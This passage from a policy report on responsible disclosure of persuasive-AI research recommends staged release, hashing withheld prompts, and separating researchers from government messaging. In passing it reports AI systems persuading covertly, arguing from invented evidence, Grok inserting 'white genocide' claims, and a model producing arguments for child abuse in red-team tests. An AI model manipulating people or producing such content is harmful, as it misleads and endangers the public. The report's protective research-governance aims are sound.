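Other researchers can't repeat a test without knowing what the model was told to do, but the same instructions may help someone run a real operation. Velez and colleagues published the full instructions for their eight-week covert chatbot, so critics can judge whether weak instructions explain the small effect. The added risk seems low, because a company that controls a chatbot could easily write its own instructions. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

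Francia and colleagues were more cautious and withheld ready-to-use prompts, participants' data and the original messages tied to real workplaces. They did print a version of their prompt with blanks in place of personal details. Removing those details protects the participants but may do little to stop an attacker, who would add a target's details anyway. Outsiders also cannot repeat any analysis that depends on the withheld text.

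Costello and colleagues put all their conversations online, including those with invented evidence for conspiracy theories. This lets anyone check how the researchers classified the claims, but it also lets them copy the arguments. A public body should instead withhold most transcripts that record how each reader reacted, as the AI Security Institute does.

The election agency could release its material in stages:

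| Material | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Test design, scoring rules, model version and results with margins of error | Everyone |
| Exact instructions and scenarios | Researchers who have passed checks and accepted the storage rules |
| Examples of failed safeguards | The model's developer, before publication |
| Transcripts that record people's reactions, and models trained to persuade | Nobody outside the team, except auditors who inspect them on site |

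The agency can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld instructions. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A researcher who later receives the instructions can then confirm that they are the ones the agency used.

FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about its 2025 results. Its update, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, reports that later versions of the companies' models made far fewer attempts to persuade on harmful topics. The warning may have helped, but the companies could have made the change for other reasons. When a public body warns a developer, it should set a publication date so that the developer has time to fix the problem but can't delay the findings indefinitely.

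In their 2026 follow-up, Kowal and colleagues printed long examples of Gemini 3 Pro's arguments for sexually abusing children, together with the instructions that produced them. The examples make the failure hard to dismiss, but the attempt rates and a general description would have supported the finding, and the researchers could have sent the examples to Google privately. A public body should take this more cautious approach, publishing the rates and a general description and sending the examples privately to the model's developer.

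### Separating research from government messaging

A government that tests persuasive AI also employs people to promote its policies. If they could read the test transcripts, they could learn which arguments work best on the public. Laws against covert propaganda wouldn't necessarily stop them from using that knowledge in openly labelled government advertisements.

The election agency should therefore keep its researchers apart from communications staff, with separate managers, budgets and file storage. Communications staff shouldn't choose test topics or see results before the public does. The agency could also require researchers who handled restricted material to wait a year before taking a government communications job. They will still remember what they learned, but the details will be less useful by then because models and campaigns change quickly.

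The barrier needs an exception for urgent warnings. If researchers discover a real campaign giving voters the wrong election date, communications staff need to correct it immediately. The researchers can tell them the false claim, where it is spreading and the correct date without handing over results on which messages changed people's minds.

Sharing test material with intelligence agencies, which may have good reason to study a foreign operation's methods, needs a written agreement with its own limits. The agreement could allow the agencies to use the material to detect campaigns and forbid them to use it to persuade the public. An outside inspector should be able to read the record of every transfer and report misuse to parliament, because one minister may be in charge of both the researchers and the people who want their results.

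These restrictions also block some beneficial uses. For example, a health department might use the withheld findings to help people stop smoking. The department can still use the published findings and run its own study with people who have agreed to help improve health messages. Volunteers who joined a study to help protect elections haven't agreed to have their conversations used to improve health messages. The consent form should promise them that the government won't use their conversations to design its own messages.
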